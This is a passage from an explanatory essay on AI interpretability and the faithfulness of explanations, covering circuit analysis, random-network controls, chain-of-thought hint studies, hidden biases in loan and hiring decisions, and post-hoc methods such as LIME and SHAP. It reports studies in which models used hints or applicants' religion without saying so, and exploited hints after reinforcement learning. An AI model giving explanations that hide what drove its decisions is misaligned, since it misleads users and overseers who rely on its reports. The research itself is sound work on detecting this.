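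Circuits can also be less specific than they look. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), removing a circuit made of whole components, such as attention heads, harms performance on unrelated tasks about as much as on the task the circuit is supposed to explain. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific, but only a small fraction of the neurons in one example's circuit also appear in the circuits for other examples of the same task.

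One reason may be that a task that looks uniform to people isn't uniform to the model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that when standard methods were tested on mixtures of two tasks that a model handles by different mechanisms, they returned a single circuit that merged the two. The paper proposes sorting the examples by how the model processes them before looking for circuits. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take one mechanism for several. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that different wordings of one task lead to systematically different circuits, but, as its title suggests, these differences don't necessarily mean that the model works differently each time.

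### Convincing results from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the people's emotions. The researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI has the same problem. Its example is a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations still correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a probe could predict this better than chance. Favourable and unfavourable reviews use different words, and even a random network preserves some of that difference in its activations.

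Explanations based on features can also be unreliable. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extracted features from trained and random language models using sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to the tool used to make the addition diagram. Another AI model then described each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description identified the text that activated it. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, even though the features differed. Features from random models tended to respond to a single word, while those from trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers.

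Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They held some of its parts at or near random values, so that it could learn much less. Its features still scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained version. For making targeted changes to a model's output, it scored 0.73 and the fully trained version scored 0.72. They also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. On the more realistic of two versions of this data, three of the designs reconstructed the data fairly well but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and nearly all of those were the most common ones.

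Given these results, high average scores are poor evidence that a tool has found the units a network uses. The results are a weaker objection to a test like the one with *Polymer*, where the interpretation of a feature predicted one particular wrong year. Even there, it would help to know how often the interpretation of a feature from a partly random tool could do the same.

### What a label adds

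People usually name a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. Suppose a researcher calls a feature the "deception feature" because it responds to passages about fraud, spies and lying husbands. It then becomes active while a chatbot is telling a customer that a sofa is in stock. The chatbot might be lying, but the feature could instead represent deception as a topic, a suspicion that the customer is a fraudster, or a resemblance to advertisements that often turn out to be scams. The measurement is mechanistic, but interpreting it as deception involves the same kind of guess that people make about a car or a game-playing agent.

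Lindsey and colleagues call their labels "very rough interpretations". In the rhyming case, the feature for "rabbit" also responds to rabbits in ordinary text, so it is not specifically a planning feature. "Planning" describes what it does at one point in the poem, and only the interventions there justify the word. Emotion labels need the same care. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that affect its outputs. A representation of the concept of fear can influence a story about a haunted house without the model being afraid.

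To justify the label "deception", researchers would have to show more than that the feature is active. Suppressing it should make the chatbot correct its false statement about the sofa. Amplifying it should make the chatbot assert things it otherwise treats as false, not just talk more about lying. The feature should also stay inactive when the chatbot is honestly mistaken, for instance because the shop's stock list is out of date. A feature that failed this last test might still help detect errors, but it would not be evidence of an intention to deceive.

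### Better controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it by running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. The real network should give a clearly stronger result. This need not take much computation. If a finding had no connection with what the network learned, the real network would beat all of 20 randomised ones only 1 time in 21, or slightly less than 5 percent of the time. Many methods need no retraining, because randomising one block of the network or shuffling the answers is enough.

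The same paper recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits equally well instead of choosing one, and state whether they are claiming that information is present, that it predicts behaviour, or that it causes behaviour. When several mechanisms fit, the remedy is to use more varied interventions. Preferring the simplest explanation often doesn't narrow the options to one. Méloux and colleagues found that they could not use simplicity to single out one circuit even in their tiny networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation.

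Another improvement is to rely less on imitations of the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of a model's own neurons can be as sparse as those made of learned features. Researchers can then trace a result through the model directly, which removes one source of error, although they still have to work out what each neuron represents. Using neurons also makes exhaustive tests like Yavuz's possible on small groups of neurons.

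### What a correct circuit leaves out

If the account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 is completely right, it predicts what kind of mistake to expect. For instance, if the rough estimate fell below 90, the answer should be 85, which is wrong by exactly ten. But the account doesn't predict whether Claude will add up the right numbers when someone gives it an invoice. Before the addition features can add the numbers, other parts of the model have to detect that the task calls for addition and find the numbers, and Lindsey and colleagues leave how this happens to future work.

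A circuit that explains one answer may not explain similar ones. In Yavuz's experiments, the same 12 neurons had a similar effect when the question was reworded but a much weaker effect on other two-step questions. Hanna and Ameisen also found that models could plan in some tasks but not others. For example, a Qwen model could prepare for the word "accountant" without preparing for the end of a rhyming line. By contrast, a simple rule based on behaviour, such as "this model refuses applicants with heavy debts", doesn't describe neurons but may cover thousands of future cases. Whenever the developer retrains the model, someone also has to check whether the old circuit still exists.

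Researchers can test how far a circuit extends by fixing it in advance, predicting what will happen on new prompts, and then running them. There is some evidence that this would be worthwhile. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2025 study in which models that used the same circuit consistently across variations of a task also did better on longer and recombined versions of it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing the causes of broader actions, such as refusing a request or recommending a product, rather than only single words. Someone looking for a hidden goal would need to do this, but few researchers have tried it so far.

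## The reasons a system gives for itself

Tracing a circuit takes expert work and access to the model's internals, but anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, and it will usually reply at once in clear sentences. Suppose a bank employee has a language model assess a loan application, and it recommends refusal. If the employee asks why and the model replies that the applicant's debts are high relative to income, that reply is a self-explanation.

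### How a model produces a reason

The model writes its reply the way it writes everything else, by repeatedly adding a token that fits the text so far. That text now includes the application, the recommendation and the employee's question. The model's training data included many passages in which people justified refusing loans, and such passages mention debts, income and missed payments. A reply about debts is therefore likely, whatever led to the recommendation. A different model that played no part in the assessment could write the same reply from the same text.

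Other features of training also make self-explanations convincing. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers optimise language models to be coherent and helpful, and that the models tend to agree with their users. It also argues that a model has no access to the process that generated its output, which may be too strong. While the model writes its explanation, attention heads can carry information from the tokens where it processed the application, so some trace of the real cause may be available. Claude's account of carrying the 1 when it adds shows that a model can describe a method it didn't use, but not that this always happens.

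Whether a model writes its reasons before or after answering also matters. Many models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, which can influence the answer in a way that a later explanation can't. But the answer may not depend on this reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which researchers cut Claude's written reasoning short or added mistakes to it. The effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task.

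### Hints that models used but did not mention

In the most common test of a self-explanation, a tester asks a question, asks it again with an added detail, and checks whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the detail. If the detail changed the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is incomplete.

Miles Turpin and colleagues established this approach for written reasoning in 2023. According to Young, they added hints to the prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the position of the answers followed a pattern. The hints systematically shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested other kinds of self-explanation and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

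In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, its reasoning still mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

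Young extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 runs, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and did not reliably increase with model size.

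These rates depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's main judge, another AI model, decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method counted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases as an acknowledgement and sent only the rest to a panel of AI judges. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each method found an acknowledgement.

| What the hint said | Main judge | Key phrases first |
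|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| This is the answer key (in a data tag) | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The professor's opinion ranks second to last by one method and first by the other. A model might write that the professor favours C, say it will solve the problem independently, and arrive at C. The second method would count this as an acknowledgement, but the main judge might not. Such differences make rates from separate studies hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model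 explain the gap.

Tests that use only misleading hints may also make models look more faithful than they are. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. By a rough keyword count, Young's models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its reasoning traces and none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap, 87.8 against 32.8 percent, and found that models hardly ever mentioned a hint in the answer without also mentioning it in the reasoning. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had acknowledged. But the prompt told them to select one answer and did not ask what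 had influenced them, so they may have simply answered briefly. Adding that question to the prompt would help separate the two explanations.

More encouragingly, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found that models tended to explain in their written reasoning how they had decoded a complicated hint, even when they could have decoded it silently, as long as nobody had told them to conceal it.

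An inserted-factor test can show that an explanation left out a factor, but it can't show that the rest of the explanation is right, because it covers only the factors the tester thought to insert. Some answers also change by chance, and asking the original question twice would show how often. If the test examines only the changed answers, a model whose explanations listed every detail of every question would get a perfect score.

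### Reasons for rejecting job candidates

Hints about a professor's opinion are artificial. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for unmentioned factors in seven language models' decisions about whether to interview job applicants, approve loans and admit students.

For each task, another AI model read 30 of the applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposed factors that might matter. It then wrote two versions of each application, one with a proposed factor and one without it. An AI judge checked whether the versions also differed in other ways, and this check removed 42 percent of the proposed factors.

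Even if a factor has no effect, some applicants will succeed in only one version, because models don't always give the same answer. These successes should be split about equally between the two versions. If most of them are in the same version, the factor matters. The researchers called such a factor unverbalised if the models cited it in no more than 30 percent of the pairs where the decision differed.

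The hiring task used 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a software engineering job. Five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender, and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. Most of these effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points. QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description listed no language requirement.

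In the clearest example, from the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 saw two applications that were identical except for one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and gave a high debt-to-income ratio as the reason. It approved the other and explained that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across 2,500 pairs, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 more approvals. It mentioned religion in only 12.4 percent of the pairs where its decisions differed.

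The employee in the invented bank would have found either explanation reasonable, since each refers to a real figure in the application and a loan officer might well have made either argument. The problem is visible only when the two explanations are compared. However, each version ran only once, so the difference in any one pair could be due to chance. The evidence that religion mattered is the imbalance across all 2,500 pairs.

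The researchers also tested their method on biases they had planted. They instructed a Gemma model to favour certain applicants, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The method detected 85 percent of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones.

The method can still miss unfaithful explanations. It counts a factor as cited if the explanation dismisses it as unimportant, though not if the explanation only repeats it from the application. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographics, and in loan cases it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a factor did affect the decision, the explanation would be worse than an omission, but the method would exclude the factor because it had been mentioned. The researchers acknowledge that their filter therefore removes too much for Grok.

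A factor can also affect the wording of a reason without being mentioned in it. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) compared models' hiring rationales for matched résumés that differed in the applicant's gender. In every model, the rationales used a larger share of adjectives about warmth for female versions and a larger share about agency for male versions. The differences were at most about 2 percentage points, too small to notice in a single rationale.

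### Supplying what was missing

The stated reason for a rejection is often that something is missing. If the stated reason for rejecting an application is a lack of proof of income, the employee can add the proof and run the bank's model again. Rastogi (2026) tested reasons of this kind in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, where the "candidates" were possible answers to quiz questions.

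In one case, Llama-3.1-8B was asked which of two films had the director who died later. The prompt included short profiles of six films. The model chose one, and its explanation for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director died in 2010. The sentence was false, but that didn't matter because the model's stated reason was only that the information was missing. With this sentence added, the model chose *The Hole in the Wall*. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football league, the model's original answer did not change.

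Few cases were this clear. The first comparison, with three models and four options per question, had about 380 usable cases. In 25 of them, the missing fact made the model switch to the option it had rejected, but the irrelevant sentence did not. In 7, only the irrelevant sentence did. This difference was statistically significant even after a correction for the study's 12 comparisons. With three other models the counts were 10 and 6, and when the original models had six options they were 32 and 15. Neither of these differences was significant after the correction.

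The strongest result came from an edit unrelated to the model's stated reason. With six options, Rastogi added the same irrelevant sentence either to the option the model had rejected by name or to one it had never mentioned. In 36 cases, the model switched to the edited option only when it was the rejected one, and in 9 cases only when it was the unmentioned one. The rejected option was often the model's second choice, so perhaps almost any change could make the model switch to it. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, such switches would have looked like evidence for the stated reason.

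A scoring mistake could also have changed the study's conclusions. Rastogi's first program for reading the models' answers sometimes recorded a model as choosing the option it had just rejected. This affected 17.1 percent of the responses he could check. If he had not corrected the mistake, he would have reported six significant comparisons instead of four.

Some of the reasons can be shown to be false just by reading the profile, without running the model again. In about 32 percent of specific rejections, the stated reason was that a fact was missing, but the profile contained it. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the other reasons caused the original decisions.

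### Predicting the next answer

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next, whereas the earlier tests looked for faults in explanations. If the bank's model really refused an applicant because of heavy debts, someone who reads that explanation should be better at predicting its decision on a similar applicant with smaller debts.

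In this test, an observer first sees a case, the model's answer and a similar new case, and predicts the model's answer to the new one. The observer then makes the prediction again with the model's explanation of its first answer. Suppose observers are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 82 percent with them. The explanations have added 12 percentage points out of a possible 30, since perfect predictions would score 100. Mayne and colleagues divide one by the other:

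(0.82 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40

A score of 1 would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct. A score of 0 would mean that they didn't help, and a negative score would mean that they made predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most pairs used real data on topics such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two details. Five language models, some of them among the 18, served as observers. The explanations of all 18 models helped the observers, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. The observers' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

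Perfect scores were not possible because models sometimes answer the same question differently. The researchers estimated that even an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would score about 0.78. The explanations scored 0.36, so this variation accounts for only part of the shortfall.

Any sensible explanation might produce the gain, whoever wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did slightly better in every family. For the leading GPT-5 models, the score was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with another model's. A model with access only to the question and the answer could therefore provide nearly nine-tenths of the benefit, and a slightly higher share in the other families.

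The small remaining advantage matters because it suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the model that outsiders can't get from its answer. Some of that information may have come from the reasoning the model wrote before answering, but the Gemma models, which write no such reasoning, also explained themselves better than other models could explain them. Still, most of the explanations' usefulness seems to come from general knowledge of what matters in such cases.

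Explanations were also sometimes badly wrong. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 had to either let the car go straight and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

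Scores were lowest on such moral dilemmas, at 6 percent on average, and highest on predicting diabetes, at 42.8 percent. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the new case differed in education level or occupation, but not when it differed in race, sex or age, so they did not mainly hide sensitive characteristics. The researchers think the models mostly struggled to express how they had used the most relevant facts.

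*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped both people and AI judges predict its answers in new cases, partly by making them less likely to assume it would repeat its first answer. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had constructed the new cases.

### Useful on average, wrong in a given case

A model's explanations can omit religion's influence on its loan decisions and still improve predictions of those decisions. Suppose the bank's model decides 1,000 applications. In 960, the applicant's debts settle the matter. In the other 40, the debts are borderline and the applicant's religion tips the decision. The model's explanations always cite only the debts.

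Without explanations, an observer predicts 700 of the decisions correctly. With them, the observer learns the rule about debts and predicts the 960 ordinary cases correctly. Even if the observer gets the other 40 wrong, that is 260 of a possible 300 extra correct predictions, a score of 0.87, which is far higher than any model achieved in the experiment. But those 40 applicants would all receive an explanation that leaves out the decisive factor.

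A prediction score suits someone who wants to know roughly how a model behaves across many cases. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that it measures the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. The score also depends on which cases the tester includes. If no two test cases differ in religion, the score can't show that religion affects the model's behaviour.

If the model's explanation omits a factor that shifts decisions by 3.7 percentage points, its remarks about debt can still be useful, because debt may decide most applications. To find out whether religion decided a particular application, the bank would have to run it many times with the sentence about religion and many times without it, because neither the explanation nor a good average score can show what decided a single case.

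### Planted reasons

Normally nobody knows a model's true reasons, so its explanation can't be checked against them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training known reasons into two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

The models learned to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary customers. In one example, Macbeth is choosing between condos that differ in five respects, such as ceiling height and natural light. For each customer, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100. The customer prefers whichever option has the higher total when each of its features is multiplied by the weight for that feature:

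score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅*a*₅

Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for natural light and −60 for ceiling height, and two condos differ only in these attributes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first condo has 0.9 for light and 0.5 for height, and the second has 0.4 and 0.1. The first scores 72 − 30 = 42 and the second scores 32 − 6 = 26, so Macbeth chooses the first.

The models saw 50 such choices per customer but never saw the weights. The researchers then gave the models new choices and used their decisions to calculate the weights they had learned. They asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature in separate conversations, so the models couldn't work out the answer by looking back at their choices. The models couldn't guess the weights from common sense either, because a customer such as Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

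The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's reports therefore accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in the actual weights (0.54 squared). The original models, without the training on choices, gave reports almost unrelated to these weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01.

The researchers then trained the models on the correct weights for half the customers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result the researchers knew of for people reporting their own weights (about 0.80). The training also raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for 100 new customers whose preferences nobody had planted.

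This is the best evidence that a model can describe what drives its choices when the conversation contains no clues to the answer. But it doesn't show how the model does this. Learning to choose dark condos may also have taught it to say it likes them, without inspecting its own workings when it answers. The researchers leave this open. They also asked directly about five listed features, which is much easier than naming an unexpected factor unprompted. A model could pass this test and still fail to mention that a hint or an applicant's religion influenced its decision.

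### Reports that change with the wording

Some self-explanations refer to the model's own state rather than a fact about the case. An example is "I refused the application because I was uncertain about the applicant's income." *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether reports of such states stay the same when only the surrounding language changes.

Grok 4, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, they had to rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool that was described as resetting their processing to a neutral state but only returned a message that the reset was complete. In a control condition, they had a tool for checking the system's status instead.

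Models' reported strain fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used the reset tool, although the task was still impossible. Claude's fell by 1.48 after the reset and not at all after a status check. The fall was smallest for GPT-5.1, which had reported little strain to begin with, and its difference between the reset and the status check could have been due to chance. The tool's description mattered most, since reported strain fell about as much when Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply neutral.

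The models might have been following what they took to be an instruction to feel better, so Szeider told them to report only on their progress and to ignore such language. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after a reset. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

Szeider gives two possible explanations. The models may have written whatever suited a story about relief, in which case the reports were unfaithful. Or the description may have changed something inside the models, much as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain, and the reports described that change correctly. Ratings alone can't distinguish the two. In either case, the ratings were a poor guide to how the task was going.

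The experiment was about reported strain, not reasons for decisions, but the bank could use the same method. It could give its model a tool that is described as improving certainty but does nothing. If the model then reported more confidence in its assessments, but the assessments did not improve, the bank should not treat "I was uncertain" as an explanation of a refusal.

### Training models to give faithful reasons

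Developers can reward a model for correctly reporting whether an inserted detail changed its answer, because testers can measure whether it did. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. It answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers add the word "secretly" before "stays late", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation should mention "secretly" because adding it changed the answer, but should leave it out if the answer had stayed the same. The model earned a reward of 1 when its explanation followed this rule and 0 otherwise.

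The researchers measured the correlation between whether a detail changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Here is an invented set of 100 cases.

| | Explanation mentions the detail | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Detail changed the answer | 40 | 10 |
| Detail changed nothing | 10 | 40 |

With 50 cases in each row and each column, the correlation is

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6

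A model would score 0 if it mentioned every detail or never mentioned any. This scoring corrects the weakness of tests that look only at changed answers.

Reinforcement learning on inserted words raised the scores from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. A different method trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their decision. They became much better at this question, but when they had to explain their answers, they still tended to deny that the word had any effect.

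The skill carried over to new sets of questions but hardly at all to new kinds of detail. Llama scored only 0.178 on hints such as a teacher's opinion after training on inserted words. Qwen showed no such transfer, and training on hints didn't help either model with inserted words. A bank that trained its model to disclose the influence of one kind of detail could not assume that the model would disclose the influence of other kinds.

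The researchers also acknowledge a flaw in the training. They labelled the details that changed each model's answers only once, at the start. Training then altered the models, so a detail that had originally changed an answer might no longer do so, and the model would still be rewarded for mentioning it. Part of the measured improvement may have come from the models' decisions shifting to match the old labels. Rechecking each detail's influence during training would avoid this.

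Even with that correction, a high score would not show that the model had examined its own decision. It might have learned which words usually change answers like its own, which an outside observer could learn too. To test this, one could train a second model on the same examples and have it predict which details influenced the first model's answers. If the second model predicted these equally well, the first would have no special knowledge of itself, though its explanations might still be useful.

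### Do these tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that standard faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. Many of these tests remove or change part of the input and check whether the answer changes. The tests rely on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020, and Herrewijnen and colleagues think all three fail for language models.

A single language model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again. This casts doubt on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It is a good objection to tests that run each question once, as most of those described above did. Repeating every version of a question would largely answer the objection, but would require more runs.

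Another assumption is that a model decides similar cases alike if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. Language models can change their answer because of a missing comma, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the detail under test. Researchers can allow for this by making an irrelevant change of the same size in the same place, as Rastogi did.

The remaining assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a model's answer may depend on what it learned in training rather than on the input. It may, for instance, still classify a film review as favourable after all the favourable words are deleted. But they accept that an unchanged answer can count as evidence against the explanation. If the explanation cited those words and the answer stays the same without them, something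 else was enough to produce it. The assumption of independence is a more serious problem, because a factor may seem irrelevant until the tester changes others too, as with the client's country in Kimi's surveillance case.

These objections are stronger against tests that delete words and leave unnatural text than against tests that compare complete, realistic cases, such as two patients of different ages. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that asking for an explanation may change the decision. A tester can check for this by comparing a model's decisions with and without the request.

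They recommend judging self-explanations partly by whether they help people make better decisions, and treating them as arguments for people to evaluate instead of as reports of the model's reasoning. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but an argument can be sound without being a faithful explanation. When the model cites high debts, the bank employee can look up the debts and decide whether they justify a refusal. Even if they do, this check will not reveal that the model would have approved an applicant of another religion with the same debts.

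## Reasons given to people affected by a decision

When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant usually can't rerun the bank's program or look inside it. She has only a letter giving one or more reasons. If a language model assessed her application, it may also have written those reasons, with the same faults as the reasons it gives for rejecting job candidates. Other lenders use one program that only turns numbers into a score, and a second program to choose which of those numbers the letter should mention.

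### Two forms of reason

These reasons usually take one of two forms. Feature scores show how much each input contributed, as in "your debts lowered your score by 20 points". A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, as in "with an income of $45,000, you would have got the loan".

The best-known methods for calculating feature scores are LIME and SHAP. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, describe LIME as fitting a simple formula that imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one applicant. LIME gets the model's output for many invented cases and gives the most weight to those closest to the applicant. It then looks for the formula with the lowest total of

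(error in imitating the model near the applicant) + (complexity of the formula)

The numbers by which this formula multiplies each input are the feature scores.

SHAP starts from the model's output for a typical applicant. It replaces the typical values with the real applicant's values one at a time and records how much each replacement changes the output. These changes can depend on the order of the replacements, so SHAP averages each value's change over every possible order. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the real applicant's output and the typical one.

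A counterfactual method searches for the nearest case that the model would have decided differently. Someone has to define "nearest" first.

### One refusal, several correct reasons

Suppose a lender uses this invented rule, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

score = 2 × income − debt

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant who earns 40 and owes 30 scores 80 − 30 = 50, so it refuses her.

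The rule is already a simple formula, so LIME recovers it. Each additional thousand dollars of income adds 2 points and each additional thousand of debt subtracts 1, so income has more influence than debt.

For SHAP, suppose the average applicant earns 45 and owes 10, and so scores 80. Compared with that average, her income of 40 lowers her score by 10 and her debt of 30 lowers it by another 20, so debt is now the main reason. But the lender could compare her with people it only just approved. If they earn 50 and owe 40 on average, their average score is 60. Compared with them, her income lowers her score by 20 and her debt raises it by 10, so debt counts in her favour.

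Counterfactual explanations can also differ, depending on how the size of a change is measured. She needs 10 more points, which she could get by earning $5,000 more or owing $10,000 less. In dollars, the change in income is smaller. But if incomes typically vary by $4,000 and debts by $20,000, the change in income is 5/4 = 1.25 times the typical variation and the change in debt is 10/20 = 0.5 times, so by this measure the change in debt is smaller.

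| Method | Income | Debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, points per extra thousand | +2 | −1 | Income |
| SHAP, compared with all applicants | −10 | −20 | Debt |
| SHAP, compared with people just approved | −20 | +10 | Income |
| Smallest change in dollars | +5 | No change | Income |
| Smallest change relative to usual variation | No change | −10 | Debt |

Every row is correct, because each answers a different question about the same rule. The first SHAP row explains why she scored lower than most applicants, and the counterfactual rows describe changes that would have been enough to change the decision. None of the rows reflects whether it would be easier for her to get a raise or pay off a debt.

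### When the explainer has an interest

Engineers who explain their own model in order to repair it want the most informative explanation they can get. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a bank that has refused a customer instead has a reason to choose an explanation that is hard to challenge, because the customer may use it to contest the refusal. The bank can do this without stating anything false, because it controls the model, the explanation method and its settings, and the reference group.

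This leaves the bank many explanations to choose from. In German Credit, a standard data set with 20 facts about each borrower, Bordt and colleagues found that a common type of model allowed more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. Replacing the model also changes the explanations, even if most decisions stay the same. On a diabetes data set, two models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but SHAP produced different feature scores for each model on a patient for whom their predictions matched. On German Credit, fewer than half the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. A bank with two equally accurate models could therefore pick the one whose explanations are less awkward for the bank.

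*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of such a choice. A bank tells a woman that she would have got her loan if she had had an income above $3,000, spent ten more years in her job and asked for $100,000 less. This is true, but the bank deliberately leaves out that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man.

A bank could also manipulate the explanation more directly. Many explanation methods query the model about combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Bordt and colleagues note that the provider can change the model's output for such cases without affecting any real applicant. The explanation would then be based partly on outputs chosen only to influence it.

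Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. Not every explanation is arbitrary, though, because a precise question may have one right answer. For example, whether the model would have approved this applicant with $5,000 more income is a matter of fact. A regulator could remove much of the bank's freedom by prescribing the explanation method, its settings and the reference group in advance, but the bank would still choose the model.

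### A simple model fitted afterwards

The loan rule above is a straight line, so LIME could reproduce it exactly. LIME's formula only approximates a more complicated model, and Babic and Cohen use an invented law school to show how the approximation can mislead. The school decides whom to admit using two numbers, the score on the LSAT entrance test and the average college grade (GPA). On 150 made-up applicants, a straight-line rule makes 9 mistakes and a small neural network makes 6, so the school uses the network.

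The school explains rejections by fitting a straight line to the network's curved decision boundary. The line and the boundary almost match near the average applicant, who has an LSAT score of 165 and a GPA of 3.6. At an LSAT score of 175, the line implies that a GPA of about 3.0 is enough, but the network requires at least 3.4. A rejected applicant with that LSAT score who relied on the line and raised her GPA to 3.2 would be rejected again.

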